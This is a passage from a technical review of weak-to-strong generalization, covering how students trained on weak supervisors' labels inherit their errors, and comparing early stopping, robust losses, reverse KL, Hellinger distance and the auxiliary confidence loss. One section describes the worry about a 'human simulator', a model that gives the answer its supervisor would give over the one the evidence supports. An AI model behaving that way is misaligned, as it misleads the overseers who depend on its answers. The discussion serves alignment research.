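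Early stopping based on the weak labels undoes only part of the decline. On the language tasks, early stopping based on the ground truth raised PGR by 15 points compared with the end of training, and using the weak labels instead achieved about a third of that gain.

Early stopping recovers so little because the validation labels come from the same supervisor as the training labels. If the student learns the supervisor's systematic errors, it agrees more with the validation labels, so training continues. The stopping rule can still detect a student that is memorizing individual training labels, since that does not improve its agreement on new questions.

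Using ground-truth labels to decide when to stop training avoids this problem but isn't a usable method, since a developer who had those labels could also train on them. Burns and colleagues also chose the best training step by its accuracy on the test set. Test scores are noisy, so picking the highest one slightly overstates the student's performance. The 15-point gain is best read as an estimate of how much accuracy the student loses by training too long.

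The confidence loss reduced this damage. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, early stopping based on the ground truth instead of the weak labels improved PGR by 15 points with naive fine-tuning, but by only about 5 points with the confidence loss.

### Testing whether errors are predictable

A more direct test is to train a classifier to predict from the input whether the supervisor will be wrong. This requires a sample of questions with both weak and clean labels. If the classifier does no better than chance on new questions, the errors are effectively random for a model of its kind, though a more capable model might still find a pattern. Training a model to predict the weak labels themselves would require no clean labels, but it isn't a substitute, because the model can do well by learning the right answers, the supervisor's errors or both.

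Burns and colleagues tested the effect of error predictability by constructing errors at both extremes. They trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family on SciQ, a set of science questions. Each supervisor saw only the first $k$ features of the activations, while its student saw more. The student could reproduce its supervisor exactly by giving the additional features a weight of zero. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and gave hard labels to another 13,000.

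In this setting, students did not improve substantially on their supervisors. The students agreed with their supervisors far more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned many of the errors. Agreement fell short of 100%, probably because the students had limited data and light regularization. The result is consistent with the misfit inequality of Charikar and colleagues, which does not guarantee any gain when the student can fit its supervisor perfectly.

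The researchers then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match the supervisors' accuracy. Students trained on these labels were substantially more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third version, the researchers randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. Training removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so a student with access to all features recovered roughly the accuracy of the 300-feature supervisor.

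The same comparison can be made with a real model's errors if there are enough clean labels to make a randomly corrupted copy. Xu, James and Ryu (2026) did this for medical images in *From Theory to Decision Rule*. The labeler was BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical figures and their captions, and the students were image networks that also received a small number of expert labels. For each dataset, they trained one set of students on BiomedCLIP's labels and another on correct labels flipped at random at BiomedCLIP's error rate. They scored the students by AUC, averaged over classes where there were several.

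| Dataset | Wrong labels | AUC with BiomedCLIP's errors | AUC with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCamelyon (cancer in lymph-node tissue, two classes) | 27.2% | 0.841–0.854 | 0.938–0.958 |
| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions, eight classes) | 20.5% | 0.592–0.738 | 0.782–0.813 |
| ChestX-ray14 (15 labels, several of which can apply) | 28.3% | 0.619–0.627 | 0.575–0.600 |

The ranges cover different numbers of expert labels, up to 1,000. On PatchCamelyon, students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels did about as well as BiomedCLIP, which has an AUC of 0.84. Larger students did not solve the problem. All six networks Xu and colleagues tried, from 8 to 89 million parameters, reached AUCs between 0.841 and 0.865 when weak labels dominated their training. These students are much smaller than the 400-million-parameter labeler, so the experiment is not weak-to-strong in the usual sense. But it isolates the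 effect of error structure, which was about 0.1 AUC on this dataset.

The result reverses on the chest X-rays because most findings are rare. Suppose a finding occurs in 20 of 1,000 images. Flipping 28.3% of the labels at random leaves about 14 of these cases correctly marked and adds about 277 false ones. With unlimited data, a student could still learn which images are more likely to show the finding, but these students had only 5,000 weak labels. BiomedCLIP classified each X-ray only as normal or abnormal, and Xu and colleagues used that label for every finding. The label is crude but still informative, because an abnormal X-ray is more likely to show any given disease. Random errors can therefore be the more harmful kind, particularly when classes are unbalanced and data is limited.

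### Six sets of labels with one error rate

Burns and colleagues made a similar comparison on their language tasks, with more than two kinds of error. For each dataset, they flipped selected correct labels to build five synthetic sets of labels with the same error rate as a weak model. With the weak model's own labels, this gave six sets that differed only in which examples were mislabeled.

| Label set | Which labels are wrong | What a student must learn to copy the errors |
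|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | those the small model gets wrong | the small model's limitations |
| Random | a random selection | each wrong label separately |
| Longest prompt | those of the longest inputs | to reverse its answer on long inputs |
| Shortest prompt | those of the shortest inputs | to reverse its answer on short inputs |
| Ceiling model unconfident | those on which the strong model trained on clean labels is least sure | which questions are hardest for a strong model |
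| Ceiling model confidently correct | those on which that model is right and most sure | to reverse the answers a strong model finds most obvious |

PGR varied widely between these sets, although all six supervisors had the same error rate. The differences must therefore come from which labels are wrong. This is the most direct evidence on language models that a supervisor's accuracy is not enough to predict its student's performance.

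The sets also produced different training curves. With a real weak model's errors, students often generalized at first and then began to learn the errors. They began to learn the errors much sooner when the errors fell on the longest prompts. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training, because they learned the correct signal in the labels without fitting the errors. The confidence loss reduced overfitting to the weak model's errors.

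A real supervisor's errors therefore lie between the two extremes of the SciQ experiment. They have enough structure for students to learn some of them, which is why accuracy eventually falls, but they are harder to learn than a rule about prompt length. Good results on random flips give little information about how a noisy-label method will handle errors the student can learn, because students can often overcome random flips with naive fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues warn that it is trivial to choose errors from which students generalize well, and that such errors are a poor model of human mistakes.

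### Making imitation trivial

In their last test, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's errors as easy to copy as possible. They stated the weak label, either "correct" or "incorrect", in every prompt and asked the student for its own view. The student could now match the weak labels by repeating a word in its input, without using the question.

| | Original tasks (approximate PGR) | Weak label in the prompt (average PGR) |
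|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

Adding the label did not change the question, the supervisor's accuracy or the student's pretrained knowledge, but naive fine-tuning recovered almost none of the performance gap. The confidence loss did better on several tasks, but its average PGR was small relative to its spread. A method that recovers most of the gap on the standard benchmark can therefore fail almost completely when the supervisor is easy to imitate.

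The test is artificial, since nobody would write a supervisor's answer into the prompt. But a model may be able to predict that answer without seeing it, which is why Burns and colleagues worry about future models that are good at predicting human mistakes. Such a model could learn to give the answer its human supervisor would give instead of the one supported by the evidence available to it. Alignment theorists call such a model a human simulator.

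Burns and colleagues conjecture that, of two students with the same ability at a task, the one better at imitating its supervisor would generalize less well from the same weak labels under naive fine-tuning. If so, their finding that larger students copied fewer errors is less reassuring than it seems, because those students' pretraining did not explicitly train them to imitate weaker models. As one check, they propose having children of about third-grade age supervise today's strongest models and seeing whether the results resemble those with weak model supervisors.

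Models' mistakes also appear to become more alike as their capabilities increase. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions, grouping them by accuracy and comparing only models from different developers. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores, meaning their errors overlapped more than expected from their accuracy. This doesn't show that strong models imitate people, and the comparisons were between models of similar ability. But if a supervisor and student make the same mistakes, the student has no better answer of its own to fall back on, and comparing their answers won't reveal the errors.

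### What the student inherits from its supervisor

If the structure of the errors matters this much, the most accurate of several supervisors may not be the best one to learn from. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) work out when this happens for a student with a fixed representation and a linear output layer, trained with squared loss. They measure a supervisor's value by the student's error after learning from its labels.

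Let $e(x)$ be the difference between the supervisor's prediction and the truth. In the simplest case, training on unlimited weak labels gives the student the closest function to its supervisor that its representation allows. The error then splits into a part $e_{\mathrm{in}}$ that the student can represent and a part $e_{\mathrm{out}}$ that it cannot. The student inherits the first part completely and filters out the second. If $r_0$ is the error that would remain even with clean labels, then

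$$\text{student's error}=r_0+E[e_{\mathrm{in}}^2],\qquad \text{supervisor's error}=E[e_{\mathrm{in}}^2]+E[e_{\mathrm{out}}^2].$$

The gain over the supervisor is $E[e_{\mathrm{out}}^2]-r_0$. When the student can represent the truth, $r_0$ is zero and the gain equals the misfit, as in the result of Charikar and colleagues. A supervisor with large errors can therefore be a better choice than a more accurate one if the student can't represent most of those errors but reproduces all of the more accurate supervisor's errors.

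Li and Cai describe two situations where the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5. If the student cannot represent the larger component of that error, the student's error is 3. If it can represent that component, its error is 6, which is higher than the supervisors' average. In an ensemble, weighting supervisors according to their own errors can nearly exclude one whose large errors the student would have filtered out. The student's error above $r_0$ can then be arbitrarily many times larger than with the best weights.

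In a simulation where the student could represent 15 of 60 dimensions, Li and Cai ranked groups of ten supervisors by accuracy and by their value to the student. When errors were equally likely to point in any direction, the student inherited about a quarter of each supervisor's error on average, and the rank correlation between accuracy and value was 0.70. When the inherited share varied much more between supervisors, the correlation fell to 0.34, making accuracy a poor guide to value.

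These results confirm in theory that accuracy alone can be misleading and explain how, but they don't show how often this happens with language models. The experiments are all synthetic, the theory doesn't cover full fine-tuning with cross-entropy, and Li and Cai leave the size of the effect in practice to future work. The six label sets that Burns and colleagues tested are stronger evidence on that point, although five of them were also artificial.

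The theory also shows that unlabeled data can't show which supervisor to choose. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, the same two supervisors and the same trained students, but different right answers. In one situation, the first supervisor's student has a squared error 1 higher than its supervisor's, while the second supervisor's student has a squared error 3 lower than its supervisor's. In the other situation, these two results are swapped.

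A small number of clean labels may be enough, however. Choosing weights for $m$ supervisors requires estimating at most $m-1$ unknown quantities, regardless of how many dimensions the student's representation has. The expected loss from imperfect weights is proportional to the number of these quantities divided by the number of clean labels. The labels must still cover the inputs on which the students differ.

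## Choosing a loss that resists wrong labels

A robust loss gives wrong labels less influence than cross-entropy does. Unlike most of these diagnostics, it needs no clean labels, and it requires no additional models or data. The robust losses that researchers have tried in weak-to-strong training mostly work by reducing the influence of labels to which the student already assigns low probability. They therefore rely on the student's current predictions, which can get worse as the student learns its supervisor's errors.

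### Generalized cross-entropy

Cross-entropy on a hard label is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the student gives to that label. This loss has no upper limit, so one wrong label that the student finds very unlikely can affect training more than several correct ones. The mean absolute error, $1-p$, never exceeds 1. It is also symmetric in the sense that Ghosh and colleagues require for noise tolerance, because in a two-class task its values for the two labels always add up to 1. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a family of losses that lies between the two:

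$$L_q(p)=\frac{1-p^q}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1.$$

As $q$ approaches 0, this loss becomes cross-entropy, and at $q=1$ it is the mean absolute error. Zhang and Sabuncu showed that the mean absolute error can perform poorly with deep networks and large datasets, so intermediate values are useful. At $q=0.7$, the losses for the two labels add up to between 1.10 and 1.43, so the loss is nearly symmetric.

The derivative of the generalized cross-entropy loss $L_q$ with respect to $p$ is $-p^{q-1}$, which is $p^q$ times the derivative of cross-entropy, $-1/p$. Generalized cross-entropy therefore weights each example's cross-entropy gradient by $p^q$. The table gives this weight for $q=0.7$, along with the label's pull, which is the size of the gradient on the label's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability). The pull is $1-p$ under cross-entropy and $p^q(1-p)$ under generalized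 cross-entropy.

| Student's probability for the label | Weight | Pull under cross-entropy | Pull under generalized cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Under cross-entropy, a label to which the student assigns probability 0.1 has nine times as much influence as one to which it assigns 0.9. Under the generalized loss, it has only about twice as much, and a label assigned 0.01 has almost no effect. Influence is greatest for labels the student is unsure about, peaking when the assigned probability is $p=q/(1+q)$, or about 0.41.

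*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) also attributes the robustness of the mean absolute error to its reduced gradient on examples where the model disagrees with the label, since those labels may be corrupt. The unhinged loss, which is also robust, instead keeps larger gradients on examples where the model already agrees with the label.

Zhang and Sabuncu tested their losses on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST with synthetic label noise, and reported that they performed well in a wide range of noisy-label scenarios. Training on a weak supervisor's labels is a different test, because the student may be able to predict the supervisor's errors.

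### When the student has learned the error

The weight $p^q$ depends on the probability the student assigns to the label, whether or not the label is correct. Suppose the supervisor has mislabeled all 100 questions in a cluster, and the student initially gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.1. Each label then has only 20% of its ordinary influence. But every label in the cluster favors the wrong answer, so its probability rises during training, and the weight rises with it. When the probability reaches 0.9, the weight is 0.93 and the protection has almost disappeared. The loss would now suppress a correct label added to the cluster, giving it a weight of only 0.20.

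The end point of training is also informative. Suppose a share $a$ of the labels in a cluster is correct and the student gives the same probability $p$ to the right answer throughout the cluster. Cross-entropy is lowest at $p=a$. For $q$ below 1, generalized cross-entropy is lowest where

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

At $q=0.7$ the exponent is about 3.3, which makes the student more confident in whichever label is more common.

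| Correct labels in the cluster | Probability of the right answer, cross-entropy | Probability of the right answer, generalized cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 40 of 100 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| none | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the student's predicted probability is on the same side of one half under both losses, so its answers are identical. With 40 correct labels, the generalized loss only makes the student more certain of the wrong answer.

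The loss can still help a student flexible enough to memorize individual labels, because it slows the memorization of isolated errors. It could also delay the learning of a systematic error, which might matter when fine-tuning lasts only one or two passes. In the mislabeled cluster, the initial pull towards the wrong answer is a fifth of its ordinary strength. But this requires a student that favors the right answer from the start. If the student starts with probabilities near one half on every question, every label gets a weight of about 0.62, whether it is right or wrong.

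### Robust losses and regularizers on the original benchmark

Burns and colleagues tried generalized cross-entropy and found no improvement over ordinary cross-entropy. They also tried several regularizers, which limit how closely a model fits its training labels or how far fine-tuning changes it.

| Method | What it changes | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | adds random errors to the weak labels | student imitated the weak labels less, but was no more accurate |
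| Stronger weight decay | penalizes large parameters | no significant improvement |
| Dropout | switches off random units during training | no significant improvement |
| LoRA (low-rank adaptation) | restricts each layer's update to a low-rank matrix | no improvement at any rank tried |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | trains the output layer first, to protect the pretrained representation | no improvement |
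| Weight averaging | keeps a moving average of the parameters during training | no improvement |
| Rephrasing | has the student reword each input and penalizes inconsistent predictions | no improvement on the datasets tried |

Adding random noise to labels that already contain errors made the supervisor harder to copy, especially early in training, but it did not improve accuracy. The ten-cluster example suggests why. If 20% of all labels are flipped at random, a cluster with 100 wrong labels still has about 80 wrong ones, while a cluster with 80 correct labels is left with about 68. The majority label in each cluster stays the same, so the student's answers do too, and the correct majority is now harder to learn from a small sample.

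Weight decay, dropout and LoRA have a related weakness. They make all the weak labels harder to fit, including the correct ones. In the misfit inequalities, a poor fit is beneficial only under assumptions that imply the student is failing to fit errors, which is not the case when a regularizer also prevents the student from learning the task.

These negative results are weak evidence. Burns and colleagues call the experiments preliminary, say they did not tune each method optimally, and report most outcomes in a sentence or two without scores. They don't give the value of $q$ they used for generalized cross-entropy. A small gain could have gone unnoticed, and a better-tuned version might do well.

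Burns and colleagues inferred that better regularization or early stopping might improve generalization substantially, because students lost accuracy when trained too long. They add that regularization could matter more for students that can fit the weak labels better than theirs did. The trials make it unlikely that a standard regularizer with default settings solves the problem, but they leave open whether regularization more generally could.

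### Forward and reverse losses

Generalized cross-entropy is defined for a single label, while the weak labels on the language and reward-modeling tasks are probabilities. A different way to change the loss uses those probabilities by swapping the roles of student and supervisor. Ordinary cross-entropy is the forward form. With $f_w$ again for the supervisor's probability of class 1 and $f$ for the student's, the reverse form is

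$$\mathrm{CE}(f,f_w)=-f\log f_w-(1-f)\log(1-f_w).$$

Forward KL and forward cross-entropy train the student identically. Reverse KL equals reverse cross-entropy minus the student's entropy, which changes during training, so the two reverse losses train the student differently.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. The table shows the four losses, in natural logarithms, for students with different views.

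| Student's probability of "yes" | Forward KL | Forward cross-entropy | Reverse KL | Reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.19 | 3.69 | 1.54 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Forward KL, forward cross-entropy and reverse KL are all lowest when the student matches the supervisor's 0.8. Reverse cross-entropy is linear in $f$, the student's probability of "yes", so it keeps falling until $f$ reaches 1. In effect, it turns the soft label into a hard one, and the supervisor's confidence affects only the size of the gradient.

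The reverse losses also penalize the student much less for confidently disagreeing with a label. When the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.01, the pull towards "yes" is 0.79 under either forward loss, 0.06 under reverse KL and 0.01 under reverse cross-entropy. Generalized cross-entropy provides similar protection and has the same limitation, which is that a correct label has little effect once the student is confident in a wrong answer.

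On hard labels, reverse cross-entropy contains the logarithm of zero, which researchers replace with a constant. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) uses $-4$, following the original version of symmetric cross-entropy, which adds reverse cross-entropy to ordinary cross-entropy. The reverse term is then $4(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the label. This is exactly four times the mean absolute error. But symmetric cross-entropy keeps the ordinary term, so an unlikely label can still have a large influence.

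With soft labels, the direction of the loss also changes how strongly the supervisor's confidence affects the student. For a student at probability 0.5, raising the supervisor's probability from 0.8 to 0.99 increases the gradient by a factor of 1.6 under the forward losses and 3.3 under the reverse ones. When a student must make the same prediction for every example in a cluster, forward KL leads it to the average of the supervisor's probabilities. Reverse KL leads it to the average of the supervisor's logits, $\log\frac{f_w}{1-f_w}$, which gives very confident predictions much more weight.

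Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.35 on 80 questions and 0.99 on another 20, and the student gives all 100 the same probability. A student trained with forward KL settles at 0.48 and answers "no". With reverse KL it settles at 0.60 and answers "yes", because the 20 confident labels outweigh the 80 hesitant ones. Reverse cross-entropy also produces a "yes". If the right answer is "yes", the reverse losses have corrected the supervisor on 80 questions, but if it is "no", they have spread a confident error to all 100. Whether they help therefore depends on whether the supervisor is more often right when it is confident. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, which is encouraging, but a supervisor can be well calibrated on average and still be confidently wrong on a group of questions.

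### Reverse losses on preference data

Yao and colleagues compared all four losses in their paper on reverse KL. The models judged which of two replies people had preferred, using one dataset about harmlessness (CAI-Harmless) and one about helpfulness (part of HH-RLHF). As in their experiments on closer imitation, the clean, weakly labeled and test sets had 4,000 examples each. They used four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and trained for one epoch. Within each family, pairing every smaller model with every larger one gives six pairs, or 12 settings over the two datasets. They averaged test accuracy over three random seeds for each setting.

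| Model family | Comparison | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | reverse KL better than forward KL | 12 of 12 |
| GPT-2 | reverse cross-entropy as good as or better than ordinary cross-entropy | 10 of 12 |
| Pythia | reverse losses better than forward losses | 7 of 12 |

If the two KL losses were equally good and the settings independent, the GPT-2 result of 12 wins out of 12 would have a probability of about 1 in 4,000. The settings share models and data, so this figure overstates the evidence, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. The Pythia result is much less convincing, because seven or more wins out of 12 would occur 39% of the time if the losses were equally good, even with independent settings.

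Yao and colleagues argue that the difference arises because the Pythia supervisors are more capable, so their labels contain less noise for reverse losses to suppress. This is plausible, but they did not test it. More broadly, they argue that forward KL makes the student match the supervisor's whole distribution, including unreliable probabilities for minor classes, whereas reverse KL makes it concentrate on the most probable class. But their preference tasks have only two classes, so there are no minor classes. Any gain in these experiments seems more likely to come from the greater weight that reverse losses give to confident labels.

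The size of the gains is less clear than their direction. The paper shows accuracies in bar charts and counts the wins, but doesn't state the differences in percentage points. It describes the improvement for Pythia as slight. A method could win 12 out of 12 comparisons by margins too small to matter in practice, and a count of wins can't be converted into PGR.

The theory also gives little reason to expect a large gain. Reverse KL has a misfit inequality that ordinary cross-entropy (forward KL) lacks, but the lack of a proof doesn't mean cross-entropy performs worse. In the synthetic experiments of *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student's gain was close to its disagreement with the supervisor under both forward and reverse KL.

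For reverse cross-entropy, Yao and colleagues prove a weaker inequality,

$$\mathrm{CE}(g,f)\le\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{CE}(g,f_w)-D(f\,\|\,f_w)\big]+\log k,$$

where $g$ is the truth, $k$ is the number of classes, and each term is an average over inputs. They call $\log k$ negligible for two classes. But $\log 2$ is exactly the loss of a student that answers 50% to every question. If the supervisor's loss is 0.4 and the divergence is 0.1, the bound is 0.84, which is worse than both the supervisor and the coin-flipping student. The inequality therefore guarantees no improvement for a reasonably good supervisor.

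Students trained with reverse losses matched or outperformed their supervisors in 10 of 12 settings for each family. Reverse cross-entropy also did better than ordinary cross-entropy when Yao and colleagues combined each with an auxiliary confidence loss, but they tested this only with GPT-2 on the harmlessness data.

They warn that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise and the supervisor's biases, because it concentrates on the supervisor's main prediction. The cluster with 20 confident labels shows how this could happen. If a supervisor confidently rejects every reply in a particular dialect, for example, a reverse loss gives those errors more weight than forward KL would. Average accuracy could still rise, so the preference results do not measure this risk.

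### Hellinger distance and other divergences

Forward and reverse KL belong to a larger family. An f-divergence compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ through a convex function $\varphi$ with $\varphi(1)=0$:

$$D_\varphi(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i Q_i\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{P_i}{Q_i}\right).$$

*When Optimizing f-divergence is Robust with Label Noise* (Wei and Liu, 2020) showed that some f-divergences tolerate label noise without an estimate of the noise rate. The result doesn't carry over directly to weak-to-strong training. Wei and Liu maximize a divergence that measures how informative the predictions are about the labels, whereas weak-to-strong training minimizes the divergence between the student's predictions and the supervisor's.

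Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, tested six such divergences against cross-entropy. The one that attracted most attention in their results is the squared Hellinger distance, which for two classes is

$$H^2(f,f_w)=\big(\sqrt f-\sqrt{f_w}\big)^2+\big(\sqrt{1-f}-\sqrt{1-f_w}\big)^2.$$

The squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 2, even when the student and supervisor are certain of opposite answers. On a hard label it equals $2-2\sqrt p$, which is generalized cross-entropy with $q=0.5$. It therefore extends to soft labels a loss closely related to the one that brought no improvement for Burns and colleagues.

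The experiments used the same GPT-2 models and preference datasets as the work on reverse KL. When the supervisor's labels were left unaltered, the only condition in which all the errors were the supervisor's own, most of the divergences performed about as well as cross-entropy. Reverse KL and the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of forward and reverse KL, were more likely to outperform it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, did slightly worse. Yao and colleagues report no particular advantage for the Hellinger distance in this condition.

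They then injected noise by replacing the soft label $y$ with $1-y$ on 10% to 50% of the training examples, so that a confident "yes" became an equally confident "no". They do not state how they selected these examples or whether they repeated the runs. If the selection was random, the added errors are the kind that students can often overcome without help. If a supervisor is 80% accurate, flipping 30% of its labels at random leaves 62% correct. The 38% that are wrong consist of 24 points of new random errors and 14 points of the supervisor's original errors. A loss can therefore improve on cross-entropy by handling the random errors better, without correcting any of the original ones.

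At noise levels from 10% to 40%, cross-entropy deteriorated markedly and the Hellinger distance was the most robust loss overall. Yao and colleagues report that, at these noise levels, the Hellinger distance sometimes beat the second-best loss by up to 3 points.

The advantage of up to 8 points comes from the 50% condition, where half of the soft labels are inverted. These are the accuracies in percent:

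| Supervisor and student (GPT-2) | CAI-Harmless, Hellinger | CAI-Harmless, cross-entropy | HH-RLHF, Hellinger | HH-RLHF, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, Medium | 37.50 | 40.38 | 47.60 | 50.00 |
| Base, Large | 30.70 | 31.95 | 55.73 | 50.33 |
| Base, XL | 31.05 | 32.58 | 59.68 | 51.10 |
| Medium, Large | 28.48 | 32.08 | 54.08 | 51.73 |
| Medium, XL | 26.35 | 31.53 | 58.45 | 56.18 |
| Large, XL | 27.90 | 30.78 | 51.73 | 51.18 |

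The 8-point gain occurs only when GPT-2-Base supervises GPT-2-XL on HH-RLHF. On CAI-Harmless, the Hellinger distance does worse than cross-entropy in all six model pairs. On average, it beats cross-entropy by 2.8 points on HH-RLHF and trails it by 2.9 points on CAI-Harmless, so the two losses are practically equal over the 12 pairs.

The Pearson $\chi^2$ and Jensen-Shannon divergences each do worse than cross-entropy in two of the 12 pairs in this condition, although Yao and colleagues, who report these results, also write that both consistently outperform it by at least 1 point.

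The 50% condition is a poor basis for choosing a loss, because labels flipped at random at that rate are useless on average. If inverted labels slightly outnumber correct ones among examples that share a feature the student can detect, that may be enough to reverse most of the student's answers. This could explain why every student on CAI-Harmless scored below 50%. Among scores below 50%, a higher one may only mean that the student learned less from the inverted labels.

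So neither advantage has been shown for the supervisor's own errors. When Yao and colleagues added a confidence term to the losses, the Hellinger distance helped less, while reverse KL and the Jeffreys divergence still performed slightly better than cross-entropy in most cases.

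## Letting the student's own predictions correct the labels

Robust losses reduce the influence of labels to which the student assigns low probability, without changing the labels. The auxiliary confidence loss instead mixes each label with the student's own prediction. It produced the largest improvement on the language tasks in the 2023 experiments, and later studies often use it as a baseline.

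### A target mixed from two predictions

The student's hardened prediction $\hat f_t(x)$ is 1 if its probability $f(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$, and 0 otherwise. Burns and colleagues train the student with cross-entropy against the target

$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x)+\alpha\,\hat f_t(x),$$

where $f_w(x)$ is the weak label and $\alpha$ sets how much the student's own answer counts. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so this equals a weighted sum of two losses, one against the weak label and an auxiliary one against the hardened prediction.

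Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.9, and the threshold is 0.5. The student's hardened prediction is 1, so with $\alpha=0.5$ the target is $0.5\times0.3+0.5\times1=0.65$. Naive fine-tuning would pull the student towards 0.3, and so towards "no". The mixed target makes the student less confident but keeps its answer at "yes".

At $\alpha=0.5$ the same holds for every weak label. If the student answers "yes", the target is one half plus half the weak label, so it is at least one half. If the student answers "no", the target is half the weak label, so it is at most one half. A fully confident opposing label brings the target to exactly one half.

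For smaller values of $\alpha$, the weak labels can still outweigh the student's predictions. If the student gives the same probability to every question in a cluster and the weak labels are hard, the average target falls on the opposite side of one half from the student's answer only when the share of labels opposing that answer exceeds $\frac{1}{2(1-\alpha)}$.

| $\alpha$ | Target for weak label 0.3 and student 0.9 | Share of opposing labels needed to change the answer |
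|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive fine-tuning) | 0.30 | more than 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | more than 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | no share is enough |
| 0.75 | 0.83 | no share is enough |

In practice, a student can still change its answers at $\alpha=0.5$, because training on one question also shifts its predictions on others. But a majority of the labels on a group of similar questions is no longer enough to change the student's answer, whether those labels are correct or wrong. In the ten-cluster example, the student learns the supervisor's systematic errors through such majorities.

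### Bootstrapping for noisy labels

Burns and colleagues relate their loss to an older method, bootstrapping. In *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014) recomputed the training targets for every batch as a mixture of the noisy label and the model's current prediction. They reasoned that a wrong label will usually conflict with what the model has learned from similar inputs. As the model improves, its predictions become more reliable, which improves the targets and, in turn, the model.

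Hard bootstrapping uses the model's most probable class, as the confidence loss does. Soft bootstrapping uses the model's probabilities, so the extra term penalizes the prediction's entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. This is true only if the gradient also flows through the target. If the target is treated as a constant, the part that comes from the model's prediction has no effect, because the prediction already matches it, and only a weakened form of ordinary training remains.

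Hard bootstrapping worked better than soft bootstrapping. On handwritten digits, Reed and colleagues corrupted labels with a fixed permutation, so that every mislabeled example of a given digit received the same wrong label. Hard bootstrapping improved results substantially, while soft bootstrapping was only slightly better than ordinary training overall. On facial expressions with subjective emotion labels, ordinary training reached 85.3% accuracy, soft bootstrapping 85.6% and hard bootstrapping 86.8%. The gain was much larger for detecting people in photographs where annotators had left some people unmarked. Average precision there rose from 30.9% to 43.6% with soft bootstrapping and 44.6% with hard bootstrapping.

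Reed and colleagues warned that too much skepticism about the labels risks producing "a delusional agent". In their digit experiment, hard bootstrapping started from a network already trained on the noisy labels and worked best with a weight of only 0.2 on the model's own prediction. Burns and colleagues use weights of 0.5 and 0.75. A large pretrained model has learned more about its task than a small network trained only on noisy digits, which may justify the higher weights, but they also make the method depend more on the student's predictions being correct.

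### The warm-up and the batch threshold

Before fine-tuning, the student has little indication of what a 1 or a 0 stands for in the task, so its early answers are a poor source of corrections. Burns and colleagues therefore increase $\alpha$ linearly from zero over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. For the largest students, $\alpha$ passes 0.5 after about 13% of training. Until then, a large enough majority of weak labels can still overturn the student's answer to a group of questions.

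The warm-up has to last long enough for the student to learn the task, but not so long that it also learns the supervisor's errors. A theoretical result in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) is consistent with this timing. In its simplified model, a nonlinear student learns from a linear supervisor. When data is abundant, the student gains its advantage early in training, and overtraining makes it worse. The analysis does not cover the confidence loss.

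Burns and colleagues set the threshold $t$ separately for each batch so that exactly half of the predictions exceed it, rather than fixing it at 0.5. Without this rule, if a student answered "yes" to everything, its hardened predictions would all be "yes" and would reinforce that answer. With the rule, the 16 least confident "yes" answers in a batch of 32 become "no", which pushes the student back towards using both classes.

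The rule assumes that the two classes are equally common, which is true of these datasets because the researchers balanced them. Even then, individual batches vary. If a batch of 32 contains 19 examples whose correct answer is "yes", at least three of the hardened predictions will be wrong. Unbalanced data would produce many more errors. If only three examples in the batch were truly "yes", the rule would still harden 16 predictions to "yes", and at least 13 of them would be wrong.

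When classes are unbalanced, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the class proportions from the weak labels, but these estimates would reproduce any tendency of the supervisor to choose one class too often. They consider the balancing practical only for tasks with few classes. Balancing had little effect for most datasets and model pairs but made a significant difference in a few.

The threshold also limits the guarantee at $\alpha=0.5$. If the batch threshold is 0.7, a student probability of 0.6 hardens to 0, so the target is below one half even though the student's probability is above it. The guarantee therefore applies to the student's hardened answer, which depends on how the student ranks the question against others in the batch.

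### The gain in 2023

For the smallest supervisor and largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) across the 22 language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. On many datasets, the student recovered nearly all of the gap, even with the smallest supervisors.

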